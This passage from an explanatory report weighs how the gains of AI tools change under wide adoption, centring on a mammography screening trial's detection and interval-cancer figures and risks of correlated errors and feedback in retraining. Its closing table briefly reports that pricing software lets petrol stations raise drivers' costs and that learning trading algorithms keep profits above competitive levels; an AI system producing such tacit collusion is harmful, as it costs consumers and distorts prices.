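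Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the higher detection rate did not come from more false alarms.

The trial's main measure was the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The true rate with AI could plausibly be from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it, so the trial does not establish a reduction. It does meet its target of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

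The trial also did not test what happens when every hospital uses the system. The researchers varied which women's images the AI helped to read, but not the share of hospitals that had it. The claim that the benefit survives copying is therefore an inference from how screening works, and it could fail in some circumstances.

If many hospitals adopted AI screening, they might compete for follow-up appointments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women in a breast-screening trial, in which radiologists called back 2.2% of those screened with AI and 2.0% of the others. Across a million women, that difference would mean about 2,000 more appointments. If clinics were already full, one hospital's extra patients could make another's wait longer, although the AI would still read each image equally well.

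Wide use could also make errors more alike, because hospitals that all use one system will tend to miss the same kinds of tumour. This does not raise the average number of missed cancers, but a faulty update could lower detection at all of those hospitals at once. A short trial might not reveal this risk, as with crowded trading strategies. Hospitals can limit it by comparing the system's results with those of radiologists who have not seen its output.

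Repeated training may also introduce errors. If later versions learn from diagnoses that earlier versions influenced, their training data may label a breast with a missed tumour as healthy. Hospitals can correct some of these records when cancers appear between screenings, but only if they trace those cancers back to the original images.

### The five cases compared

The effects below come from wider use. The trading result comes from simulations, and the mammography entry is an expectation that no trial has yet tested.

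| Policy | Who competes | Who responds | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written job applications | Applicants for the same job | Employers, who trust letters less and reputation more | Applicants' advantage falls; employers lose information |
| Pages rewritten for AI search | Websites seeking the first citation | Nobody in the benchmark; a real search engine might | Gain per adopter falls towards zero |
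| Petrol pricing software | Nearby stations | Rival stations, which match price cuts faster | Adopters' margins rise; drivers pay more |
| Trading algorithms that learn | Traders with the same information | Other algorithms, which punish large orders or share a cautious bias | Profits stay above the competitive level; prices become less accurate |
| AI-supported mammography | Nobody, unless follow-up clinics are full | Tumours do not respond | Detection should stay the same; errors may become more alike |
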